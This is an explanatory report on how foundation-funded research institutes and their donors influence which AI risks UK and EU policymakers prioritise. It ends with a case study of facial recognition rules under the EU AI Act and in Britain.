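# How foundation-funded research institutes influence which AI risks the UK and EU governments prioritise

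## Research institutes, risk framing and how influence is tested

Since the 2010s, charitable foundations have funded several research institutes, bodies outside government and industry, that publish work on artificial intelligence (AI) to inform policy. Some have tried to persuade the British government and the European Union (EU) to prioritise some AI risks over others. One group stresses near-term harm, meaning damage that AI systems already do or could soon do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud or sexual deepfakes. The other stresses catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme form, the chance that AI ends humanity or destroys its prospects.

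Ministers and legislators have little time, so the risks they treat as urgent tend to get the laws, the money and the new public bodies. It is hard to establish whether an institute influenced their choice, because companies, newspapers, trade unions and other governments are usually pressing them at the same time.

### The two groups

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up in 2018. Its subjects include biometrics (such as facial recognition), AI in public services, and regulation. In its *Strategy 2025–28* (2025), director Gaia Marcus says her staff ask whether a new technology works, whether it works in a real hospital or school, and whether it works for everyone.

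The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, is American but employs a fellow for EU policy. It concentrates on commercial surveillance, the power of a few very large companies and the lack of public accountability. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch says in its *Vision, Mission & Values* that it wants algorithmic systems to benefit "the many, not the few". Its staff build tools to examine automated decisions, explain the results to the public and campaign for transparency rules. This makes it partly a campaign group, a body that mainly mobilises support for a demand. EDRi, Europe's network of digital rights organisations, is even more of a campaign group. Under the rules in its *Our Network*, members must defend civil and human rights in information technology, stay independent of commercial and political interests, and work through advocacy, litigation or campaigning.

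The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, focuses on catastrophic risks. Its *Our mission* page gives its purpose as steering transformative technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". FLI lobbies, runs public outreach and funds other researchers, and it works on nuclear war as well as AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. It mainly studies the threat that general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide range of tasks, may pose to security, both now and in more extreme forms later. Its alumni have gone to work in government and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

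The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district. It works on what it calls extreme risks, including engineered pandemics and the handover of important decisions to AI. Its founders were open about wanting to change the government's priorities. They thought that immediate political issues constantly draw policymakers away from long-term problems, and they offered government "extra hands" to put this right. CLTR also takes some of its ideas from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's donors fund work on catastrophic AI risk.

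The division is less clear in practice. GovAI also supports research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable corporate decisions, because its staff think the remedies for many AI risks overlap. The Future of Life Institute has run a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, and it paid for a database of political deepfake incidents, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a page by GRAIL, the Purdue University laboratory behind the database. CLTR counts accidents in critical infrastructure among its extreme risks. Marcus, from the other side of the division, writes that people who see AI as an existential threat and people who see it as clever but trivial both have an incomplete account.

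AlgorithmWatch has set out its disagreement in detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, as the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, no violation of anyone's rights today can weigh as much. The 1% figure, they add, usually comes from asking experts for their opinions rather than from observed frequencies.

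This seems right about one argument for worrying about catastrophe, but it doesn't answer another. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster in the next twenty years can be alarmed for the people alive now, without considering future generations. The dispute is then about whether 5% is a sensible estimate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They think the disagreement stems partly from differing estimates of the risk of uncontrollable AI and partly from differing values (the greatest good for the greatest number against priority for the worst off). They also object to the labels, since bias will be around for a long time despite being called "near-term", and a system that escapes control could do serious damage within a decade.

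Still, the two sides do disagree. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers replied angrily that it ignored harms companies were already causing. The AI Now Institute has publicised a piece titled "How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business". Yet Bristow and colleagues point out that both sides support many of the same policy proposals and distrust the companies' promises.

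*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares both groups with a common opponent, the accelerationists, who see regulation itself as the danger because it holds up growth. An institute that wants ministers to worry about biased hiring software is therefore competing with people worried about extinction and with people who oppose regulation.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing means presenting an issue so that one cause, victim and remedy stand out. The communication scholar Robert Entman gives the standard account in *Framing* (1993). A frame, he writes, selects some parts of reality and makes them more noticeable, and in doing so can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is American news in the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as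 the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

Institutes can describe the same new chatbot in different ways. An institute in the near-term group might say that it repeats stereotypes about job applicants because a company released it without proper checks, that this harms people with little power to complain, and that the remedy is audits and a right to redress. An institute in the catastrophic group might say that it is a step towards systems nobody can control, that companies racing each other are the cause, that everyone is at risk, and that the remedy is compulsory safety testing of the most capable models. Both descriptions could be true, but if a government accepts only one, its choice will affect whom it hires and what law it writes.

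A frame's omissions also matter. Entman notes that the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, and that negotiation was outside the range of respectable opinion. A single word can also exclude a concern. Bristow and colleagues object to using "safety" only for extinction because it implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it picks out. Entman warns, however, that a frame in a document may not affect its readers. The best-known demonstrations that framing works come from experiments. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, 72% of subjects chose a disease programme that would save 200 of 600 people, but only 22% chose the identical programme when they read that 400 would die.

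Agenda-setting is influence over which problems a government attends to, as distinct from what it decides about them. The term comes from research on the news. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, none of whom had yet committed to a candidate. They asked which issues mattered most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' priorities was nearly perfect, at 0.967.

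McCombs and Shaw wrote that this number did not prove agenda-setting. Editors might have been following their readers' priorities. They did check one rival explanation, that voters only noticed news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. Later researchers asked which features of an issue the media stress, and Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) say that this brought agenda-setting research closer to the study of framing.

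The usual starting point for studying governments' priorities, as distinct from voters', is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon saw three streams running through politics more or less independently: problems competing for attention, proposals worked out by experts, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally a short "policy window" opens, and someone can join the streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", a phrase that Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*. AI Now has adopted this vocabulary, describing its approach as finding and using "actionable policy windows".

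*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the research since Kingdon and reports Thomas Birkland's finding that whether a crisis opens a policy window depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. This is a good argument for funding an institute in years without a crisis. Once a proposal reaches the agenda, it still has to survive vetoes and the balance of party votes in a second, "decision" window. Some ways of framing AI also seem to gain political attention more easily than others. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention on social media led the US Congress to attend to the economic side of AI but had no such effect for its ethical side. Britain and the EU may differ.

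Kingdon's scheme fits almost anything, which is its weakness. Once a law has passed, a researcher can always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that came together beforehand. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply the scheme superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. It is more useful for deciding where to look for an institute's influence than for proving that the institute had any.

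### Where outsiders can intervene

In Britain most laws start in a government department. Officials often publish a proposal and invite comment, and an institute can send a consultation response, which is a written submission to a government or parliament that has asked for views. Ministers bring a bill to the House of Commons or the House of Lords, where members debate its principles, go through it clause by clause, amend it and vote. The other House does the same, the two Houses settle their differences and the monarch gives assent. During this process, outsiders can give evidence to committees, brief members and give them draft amendments. Ministers can also do much without a bill, such as creating a new body or issuing guidance. In those cases a secondment, the temporary posting of an institute's employee inside government, may have more influence than any submission.

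The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all laws, normally after a consultation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each work out their own changes. Negotiators from all three then agree the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on it. An institute can write to the Commission, offer amendments to the members of the Parliament handling the proposal or lobby a national government, and if one does not respond, it can try another. Access is much harder to get during trilogues but often improves afterwards, because the Commission still has to write guidelines and, under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, outside experts help to draft codes of practice.

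### Four kinds of evidence

Institutes do claim influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute says it has "shaped and influenced" the governance of biometrics, the design of Covid-19 contact tracing and the AI Act, although it also describes itself as one contributor in a network of people and organisations. Such claims need checking because donors like to hear them. There are four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: presence, timing, textual match and the elimination of rival explanations.

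Presence means that the institute took part or that officials cited it. For example, its director sat on a panel, or its report appears in a government footnote. This proves little beyond access, because officials often consult people whose advice they ignore, and also cite research to support decisions they have already made.

It is slightly better evidence of influence if ministers, legislators or journalists paid more attention to a danger after the institute acted than before. But competent institutes choose when to act. If AI Now is good at spotting when policy is likely to change, its reports will tend to come out shortly before policy changes even if nobody in government reads them.

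A textual match, where the institute's wording or proposal appears in a bill, speech or guidance, is stronger evidence of influence. Its strength depends on how unusual the wording is, since many organisations ask for "transparency" but two rarely arrive at the same unusual definition independently. Even then, the institute and the policymakers may both have copied a third text, or an official may have told the institute what was coming.

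Evidence of influence is strongest when someone has examined the rival explanations and found them insufficient. In AI policy, the usual ones are a scandal, a product launch, industry lobbying and a change of government. Industry needs special care because Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé summarises, describe the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some issues over others, present their own platforms as solutions and fund research. These tests probably undercount advice that keeps something out of a law, because when an adviser persuades a minister to drop a bad clause, the final text has no wording to compare with the advice.

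Suppose, as an invented example, that a British department asks for views on employers' use of software to screen job applicants. In March an institute called Harbour replies that employers should log every automated rejection, keep the log for 30 months and show it to the applicant within one month of a request. In November the government publishes a bill, and one clause contains all three requirements, with the same figures.

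It is easy to show that an institute took part in a consultation. The department's summary of responses names Harbour among 200 respondents and quotes it twice, so the department read Harbour's submission, but it presumably read the other 199 too.

For timing, suppose that members of Parliament raised the subject four times in the six months before March and 21 times in the six months after. Suppose also that 18 of those 21 came after a newspaper revealed in May that a supermarket's software was turning away applicants over fifty. Harbour's submission is very unlikely to have prompted those 18 questions, because the department had not yet published it.

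The text is mixed evidence of influence. British data protection law already allows organisations one month to answer a person's request for their data, so whoever drafted the clause could have taken that figure from there. But no other law uses the 30-month period for a similar purpose, and no other respondent suggested it. A trade union asked for logs but did not specify a period.

The supermarket scandal may explain why ministers found time for a bill by November, but not why they chose 30 months. The other rival explanations do not account for the figure either, since employers' lobbyists wanted no logs and the government did not change. The department's drafts, released under a freedom of information request, show a period of 12 months in January and 30 in June, with a note in the June version referring to Harbour. On this evidence, Harbour very probably set the retention period. It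 did not put automated hiring on the government's agenda, because the department was already drafting rules in January, two months before Harbour wrote, and the newspaper's coverage explains most of Parliament's later interest. If the January draft had already specified 30 months, it would be more likely that a civil servant had mentioned the figure to Harbour.

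## Who funds the institutes

Nobody pays institutes to answer consultations, so one like the invented Harbour needs a donor to cover its salaries in the years before a bill appears. That donor will usually have views about which dangers matter. The real institutes depend on a fairly small group of foundations and rich individuals. Accounts, grant announcements and annual letters show roughly who pays for what.

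### Donors to near-term work

The Nuffield Foundation was established in 1943 and is funded from the fortune of Lord Nuffield, a car manufacturer. In 2018 it committed £5 million over five years to set up the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its partners in the project included the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust, techUK (the trade association for British technology companies) and part of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

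Nuffield now spends more than twice as much a year on Ada as it first promised. The accounts in the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report 2025* (2026) put Ada's spending that year at £2.87 million. Nuffield supplied £2.17 million of this, and outside grants for particular purposes covered the other £0.70 million. Ada had spent more in 2024, £3.23 million, and the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024* shows that outside donors paid for half of it. Those donors are less steady than Nuffield. They gave Ada £331,000 in new grants in 2023, £1.86 million in 2024 and £376,000 in 2025. (The text of the 2025 report still lists "increased expenditure" on Ada. The same sentence appears in the 2024 report, when it was true, so somebody probably forgot to change it.)

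The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* page lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council (a public body), the Health Foundation, and Luminate (another Omidyar organisation). None of them could easily replace Nuffield, whose investments stood at £596 million at the end of 2025. But Nuffield's formal commitment to Ada runs only to 2026, eight years after the institute began. At the end of 2025 Nuffield had £1.26 million set aside for Ada, enough for about seven months at that year's rate of spending. Ada's strategy runs to 2028, so its staff presumably expect a renewal.

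The European AI & Society Fund pools money from many foundations and passes it on to public interest groups across Europe. The Fund's *Our impact in 2024* reports €3.5 million in new grants that year, to 45 organisations and 14 fellows. Granted AI, a directory of grants, gives a second-hand figure of €4 million for 2025. The Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* puts total grants since 2020 at €13.6 million. That leaves about €6 million for the four years from 2020 to 2023, so the Fund's giving has grown quickly.

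The 18 partners raised their €10 million in 18 months. They include the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose money comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, and the AI Collaborative, which is also part of Omidyar's group. The Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij has added €1 million. Ada is a recipient as well as a fellow advocate. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, the interviewer addresses Dunlop, then Ada's policy lead in Brussels, as a member of the Fund's "community of grantees".

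### Donors to work on catastrophic risk

The largest donor on this side is Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to the treatment of farm animals. A little over $200 million came from newer donors. Most of the rest came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff, so the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving.

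Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety (research into making AI systems reliable and controllable) rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. That total excludes its AI governance grants, which would normally fund a policy institute. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the governance team expected its own giving to keep growing in 2026. But Berger thought AI grants as a whole might not rise much that year, because his staff could do more good in the long run by helping to start new organisations.

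Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Advisers rate the applicants, and Tallinn and a few other donors pay for the grants, which have totalled tens of millions of dollars annually in recent years. In 2023 the fund was the main donor to CLTR, the Whitehall think tank.

Tallinn also co-founded FLI, which is unusual in having large funds of its own. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, which is in the same range as Nuffield's whole portfolio. FLI can use this money both to employ its own lobbyists and to make grants to others. It reportedly declared lobbying costs of about €447,000 in one recent filing to the EU's transparency register.

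### The scale of industry lobbying

Technology companies spend far more than this in Brussels. Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, which AlgorithmWatch published in 2023, compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million that the European AI & Society Fund was then spending annually, a ratio of about 56 to one. In October 2025 the lobbying monitors Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the industry's spending at €151 million a year, about 38 times the Fund's €4 million. The ratio fell because the Fund's spending grew faster than the industry's.

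| What the money is | Sum | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuffield's founding commitment to Ada | £5 million over five years | 2018 | Nuffield Foundation |
| Ada's total spending | £2.87 million | 2025 | Nuffield Foundation |
| European AI & Society Fund, new grants | €3.5 million | 2024 | European AI & Society Fund |
| European AI & Society Fund, grants | €4 million | 2025 | Granted AI |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | over $1 billion | 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
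| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety only | $157 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| Buterin's gift to FLI | about $665 million | 2021 | FLI |
| FLI's declared EU lobbying costs | about €447,000 | one recent filing | EU transparency register, as reported |
| Technology industry's EU lobbying | €113 million a year | reported 2023 | Marsh |
| Technology industry's EU lobbying | €151 million a year | reported 2025 | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl |

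These ratios are rough. The companies' money covers every digital subject, from copyright to online advertising, and the Fund is not the only donor to European civil society. Marsh's comparison also leaves out donors who fund work on catastrophic risks, although he complains that organisations working on frontier risks are well resourced. Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025 came to about €140 million, nearly as much as the whole industry spent on lobbying in Brussels and more than thirty times the Fund's grants. Most of that money pays for research rather than lobbying, and much of it stays in the United States, so the gap between the two groups' policy budgets in Britain and the EU is certainly smaller, though probably still large.

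### How a donor could affect an institute's priorities

The simplest way for a funder to influence what an institute studies is through the terms of the grant. The Nuffield Foundation has an endowment, a sum it invests so that it can live off the returns. In 2025 it withdrew £39.8 million from the endowment to spend, mostly from rises in the value of its investments. The Ada Lovelace Institute has no endowment, but Nuffield funds its work in general, so its staff can spend a year on a subject that no outside donor has asked about. Outside grants, which usually come with restrictions, paid for half of Ada's work in 2024.

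Open Future's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives an example of how a restricted grant can affect what an institute studies. Open Future, a European institute that works on digital policy in the public interest, began studying how public investment, private capital and industrial lobbying steer AI in Europe after a donor called Collaborative AI agreed to pay for the work. The donor may not have suggested the subject, but without the grant Open Future would probably have written much less about it.

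The European AI & Society Fund gives both flexible and project-specific grants. It has renewed 14 long-term flexible grants worth €1.8 million in total, or about €129,000 each, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. It has also launched Building Narrative Power, a €2 million programme that pays organisations to develop and test "public-interest narratives" about AI on three themes: data centres, jobs and young people's lives. The programme funds framing, in Entman's sense, and the Fund chose the harms before anyone applied.

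Coefficient Giving's staff face a similar tension. Berger warns them against thinking that they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", but he also wants them to take responsibility for whole problems and find founders for organisations that don't exist yet. In January 2026, the AI governance team closed an open call for proposals and had staff spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. This could be a very good use of money, but the donor's view of what the field lacks will count for more relative to applicants' views.

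Training is another route, and possibly a more effective one. Berger describes how his organisation gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a student side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Its first full cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Berger says they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. (He also discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.)

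An official who came through a programme like this was already worried about catastrophic risk when she applied. The donor helped her reach a position where that concern could influence policy, and nobody had to tell her what to think.

Nuffield also funds doctoral students to spend three months at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs members of both Houses. It awarded seven places at the end of 2024 and raised the award from £7,000 to £8,000. The students can come from any natural or social science, so the scheme is unlikely to spread a particular view of AI.

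### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some donors own parts of the companies that the institutes want governments to regulate. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Berger writes that the AI boom "seems poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy", so more donors will probably have ties to AI companies.

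Critics think these donors could gain from rules that only the largest laboratories can afford to follow, or from officials believing that only those laboratories understand the danger. Marsh says talk of catastrophe may be partly an attempt to protect market power, capture regulation and build hype, though he calls this the most cynical reading. Some people who worry about catastrophe share the suspicion. Andrea Miotti, who later led ControlAI, which campaigned for Britain's superintelligence bill in 2026, said in 2023 that mixing with AI companies had made effective altruism's AI branch "very subservient" to them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said on its *About us* page, while the AI Act was still a proposal, that it "works closely with leading AI developers" to prepare its policy positions.

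A captured institute would probably avoid asking for things that cost its donors money, and outsiders can check this. FLI's 2023 letter fits the capture theory fairly badly, because the pause it asked for would have held back Anthropic and DeepMind, and Tallinn signed it. The letter does not rule the theory out, though, since the pause applied to systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 and so would have held OpenAI back more. Proposals to license the most capable models fit the theory better, as a licence can keep small competitors out. Moskovitz reportedly moved much of his Anthropic holding into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, which removes the prospect of personal profit but not his interest in the company doing well.

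Institutes that focus on near-term risks have weaker ties of the same kind. The Omidyar and Hewlett fortunes came from technology, and a trade association for technology companies helped found Ada. Nuffield keeps 72% of its portfolio in global shares, so it very likely owns shares in some of the biggest AI companies. It has deliberately invested less in them than their share of the market, because its fund managers thought it unwise to depend so heavily on seven American companies. This partly explains why its investments returned 9.5% in 2024 while its benchmark returned 17.8%.

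### Whether donors' beliefs select the risks

The broader charge is that, even if nobody is greedy, donors' beliefs about the future determine which dangers get researchers, and governments then wrongly assume that the dangers with the most researchers are the biggest.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), the main study here, treats people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares moral convictions and standards for what counts as knowledge. It identifies four mechanisms that developed and spread the group's ideas: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Funding can play a part in each. For example, whoever funds a prize chooses the question, and free career advice will tend to steer people towards jobs the adviser thinks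 important. In a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed argued that members of the community have spread so widely through industry, academia and policy organisations that they are sure to keep a voice in the debate.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2025 comparison of the two fields, also describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the safety field's direction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's work to describe a small group that has outsized influence over policy, relies on trust and reputation, and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders could challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that the field developed largely outside universities,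 so it avoided academia's baggage but perhaps also missed some of its strengths.

Foundation grants very likely affected which organisations were available to advise governments on AI. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when very few other philanthropists were interested. By 2023 organisations were ready to advise governments, and three of the four that the British government's AI taskforce named as partners that year had money from donors in or close to the effective altruism movement.

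But this evidence can't establish that the money made people worry about the wrong thing. Observing a close community can show how a belief spreads through it, but true beliefs spread in the same ways as false ones. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so we can't tell from their study whether near-term researchers, who have their own forums, fellowships and shared jargon, work very differently.

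Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, defended the donors in 2023. He said that people inspired by effective altruism were warning about AI before the current laboratories existed, and that many of his organisation's grantees supported strong regulation that industry opposed. The second point is stronger because people can observe it. But it only answers the accusation of serving companies, not the one about worldview, since a donor may sincerely want strict rules and still have picked the wrong danger.

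Berger, who ran the global health side of the organisation for years, says he was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind because he kept expecting AI progress to slow down and it didn't. His organisation also funds some work on less extreme questions. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

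Donors who focus on near-term risks also have a worldview. The European AI & Society Fund launched a five-year strategy in January 2026 that aims to "break the stranglehold of tech corporations", in the words of the Fund's host, the Network of European Foundations. More than half of the organisations the Fund supports work on social and environmental justice, according to its *Annual report 2025*. An institute that concluded the largest AI companies were behaving reasonably well would fit poorly with that strategy. The criticism that funders determine which risks institutes study therefore applies to both groups, but more strongly to institutes focused on catastrophic risks, mainly because they have received more money from fewer people.

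Relying on a few donors can also leave an institute in financial trouble if one of them fails. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did the foundation of its owner, Sam Bankman-Fried. One AI safety group promised to return the $1.25 million it had received from the foundation.

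## Facial recognition in the EU and Britain, 2019 to 2026

Steady funding from Nuffield allowed the Ada Lovelace Institute to study facial recognition for years while British ministers showed little interest in a new law. Over the same period, a coalition of European campaign groups asked the EU to ban most uses of it in public. Both were concerned about the same near-term harm, that cameras can now identify people in the street without their agreement and usually without their noticing. The EU passed restrictions in 2024. By mid-November 2026 the British government had promised a law but not yet introduced a bill in Parliament.

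Police use the technology in two main ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone the software picks out. Retrospective recognition compares a picture from a crime scene, often from CCTV or a phone, with photographs of people the police have arrested before. Ten forces in England and Wales have used live recognition, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), and police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the national database. Faces, like fingerprints and voices, are a kind of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person.

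### Reclaim Your Face and the EU's ban

The European Commission was considering restrictions before the campaign started. In January 2020 journalists obtained a draft of its white paper on AI, in which officials suggested a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the paper a month later, and promised a public debate instead.

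Twelve groups launched Reclaim Your Face in November 2020 and soon had more than 5,000 signatures, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020) by the American privacy organisation EPIC. The coalition, led by the digital rights network EDRi, had grown to 22 groups by January 2021, according to EUbusiness, and later passed 40. AlgorithmWatch, a member, had surveyed automated systems across Europe in 2020, and its *Reclaim Your Face* page lists the vast increase in biometric technology, especially face recognition, as a major finding.

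The coalition's main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission. If a million people from at least seven countries sign within a year, the organisers get a meeting with the Commission and a hearing in the Parliament. The Commission must reply within six months, but it doesn't have to propose a law. On Reclaim Your Face's *Get involved in our campaign* page, the organisers called the initiative "a powerful tool for getting our topic onto the EU agenda". The European Commission (2021) registered it on 7 January, and EDRi (2021) opened it for signature on 17 February. It fell far short of a million signatures, so the Commission never had to reply.

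The initiative's organisers wanted EU law to prohibit indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance, according to Wahl (2021) in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*. The ban would apply to both companies and public authorities, and would cover developing intrusive systems as well as using them. The organisers also wanted to stop trials, according to Biometric Update's *EU citizens initiative calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance systems*.

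The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 was much narrower. It would have banned only live identification by police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding particular victims such as missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in 32 kinds of serious crime. Shops could keep using facial recognition, subject to data protection law, and police could use it to search recorded footage.

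The campaigners then found allies inside the EU's institutions. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for a general ban on the automatic recognition of people in public places by anyone. In October the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, by 377 votes to 248. Germany's new governing parties agreed in November that European law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, including a ban on live identification with no exceptions. The European People's Party, the large centre-right group, had tried and failed to restore the police exceptions.

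National governments wanted the exceptions and got them in the trilogue of December 2023. The table compares the campaigners' demands with the Parliament's position and the final law. The demands come from the citizens' initiative and a joint statement that EDRi and more than 100 other organisations published in November 2021.

| Practice | Campaigners' demand, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
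|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Ban for police and companies, including trials | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police only, with three exceptions |
| Identifying people in recorded footage | Ban in public places | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a court's permission | Police may search for a particular suspect if a court or independent authority agrees |
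| Reading emotions | Ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Ban | Ban, with a narrow medical exception | Ban on inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality, with exemptions for police data |
| Developing live systems | Ban | Companies may develop and sell them | Companies may develop and sell them |

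Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited practices, lets police use live facial recognition in public under three exceptions. They may use it to find a missing person or a specific victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. Finally, they may use it to look for someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must agree beforehand, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police cannot use an exception until their country passes a law allowing it. The Act does not cover national security.

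The weaker rule for recorded footage could be as important as the exceptions. In March 2025, a month after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, a move widely understood to target the Budapest Pride march. Campaigners said this broke the Act, but that depends partly on how quickly the police run the search, because the strict ban covers only "real-time" use.

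It is unclear how much of this the coalition caused. The timing is poor evidence of its influence, since the leaked white paper shows that officials were considering a ban ten months before the campaign began. The Commission's 2021 text also contains almost nothing distinctive to the coalition. The Parliament's 2023 position matches the coalition's demands much more closely and includes most of the biometric demands in the 2021 joint statement, but the data protection authorities had asked for nearly the same bans five months before that statement. They had even suggested a health exception to the ban on reading emotions, which the final Act includes. Another late addition, a ban on building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet, was an obvious response to Clearview AI, an American company that the *New York Times* exposed in 2020 for collecting about three billion pictures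 and selling searches to police.

The coalition probably helped to widen the Parliament's position by supplying sympathetic members with clauses and keeping the subject under discussion for two and a half years, though it was one of several sources for those clauses. The failed petition shows that this influence did not come from mass pressure. The coalition lost most of the argument over live police use once the governments joined the negotiations.

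The Ada Lovelace Institute also worked on the Act, through legal analysis rather than a campaign. In 2022 it published a warning by Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, that the ban could leave people with less protection than before. Because the Act harmonises rules across the EU, countries with stricter limits on biometrics might have had to loosen them, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*. The final Article 5 lets countries pass stricter laws on remote identification, which deals with part of her objection, though governments protective of their own powers may have wanted that provision anyway.

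### The Ada Lovelace Institute's research in Britain

The institute began with a YouGov survey of 4,109 adults, published in September 2019 as *Beyond Face Value*. Most accepted some police use of facial recognition, but 55% wanted the government to restrict it and 46% wanted a right to opt out. Respondents were far more hostile to its use in shops, schools and job interviews. The institute asked companies to voluntarily stop selling the technology until the public had had a say.

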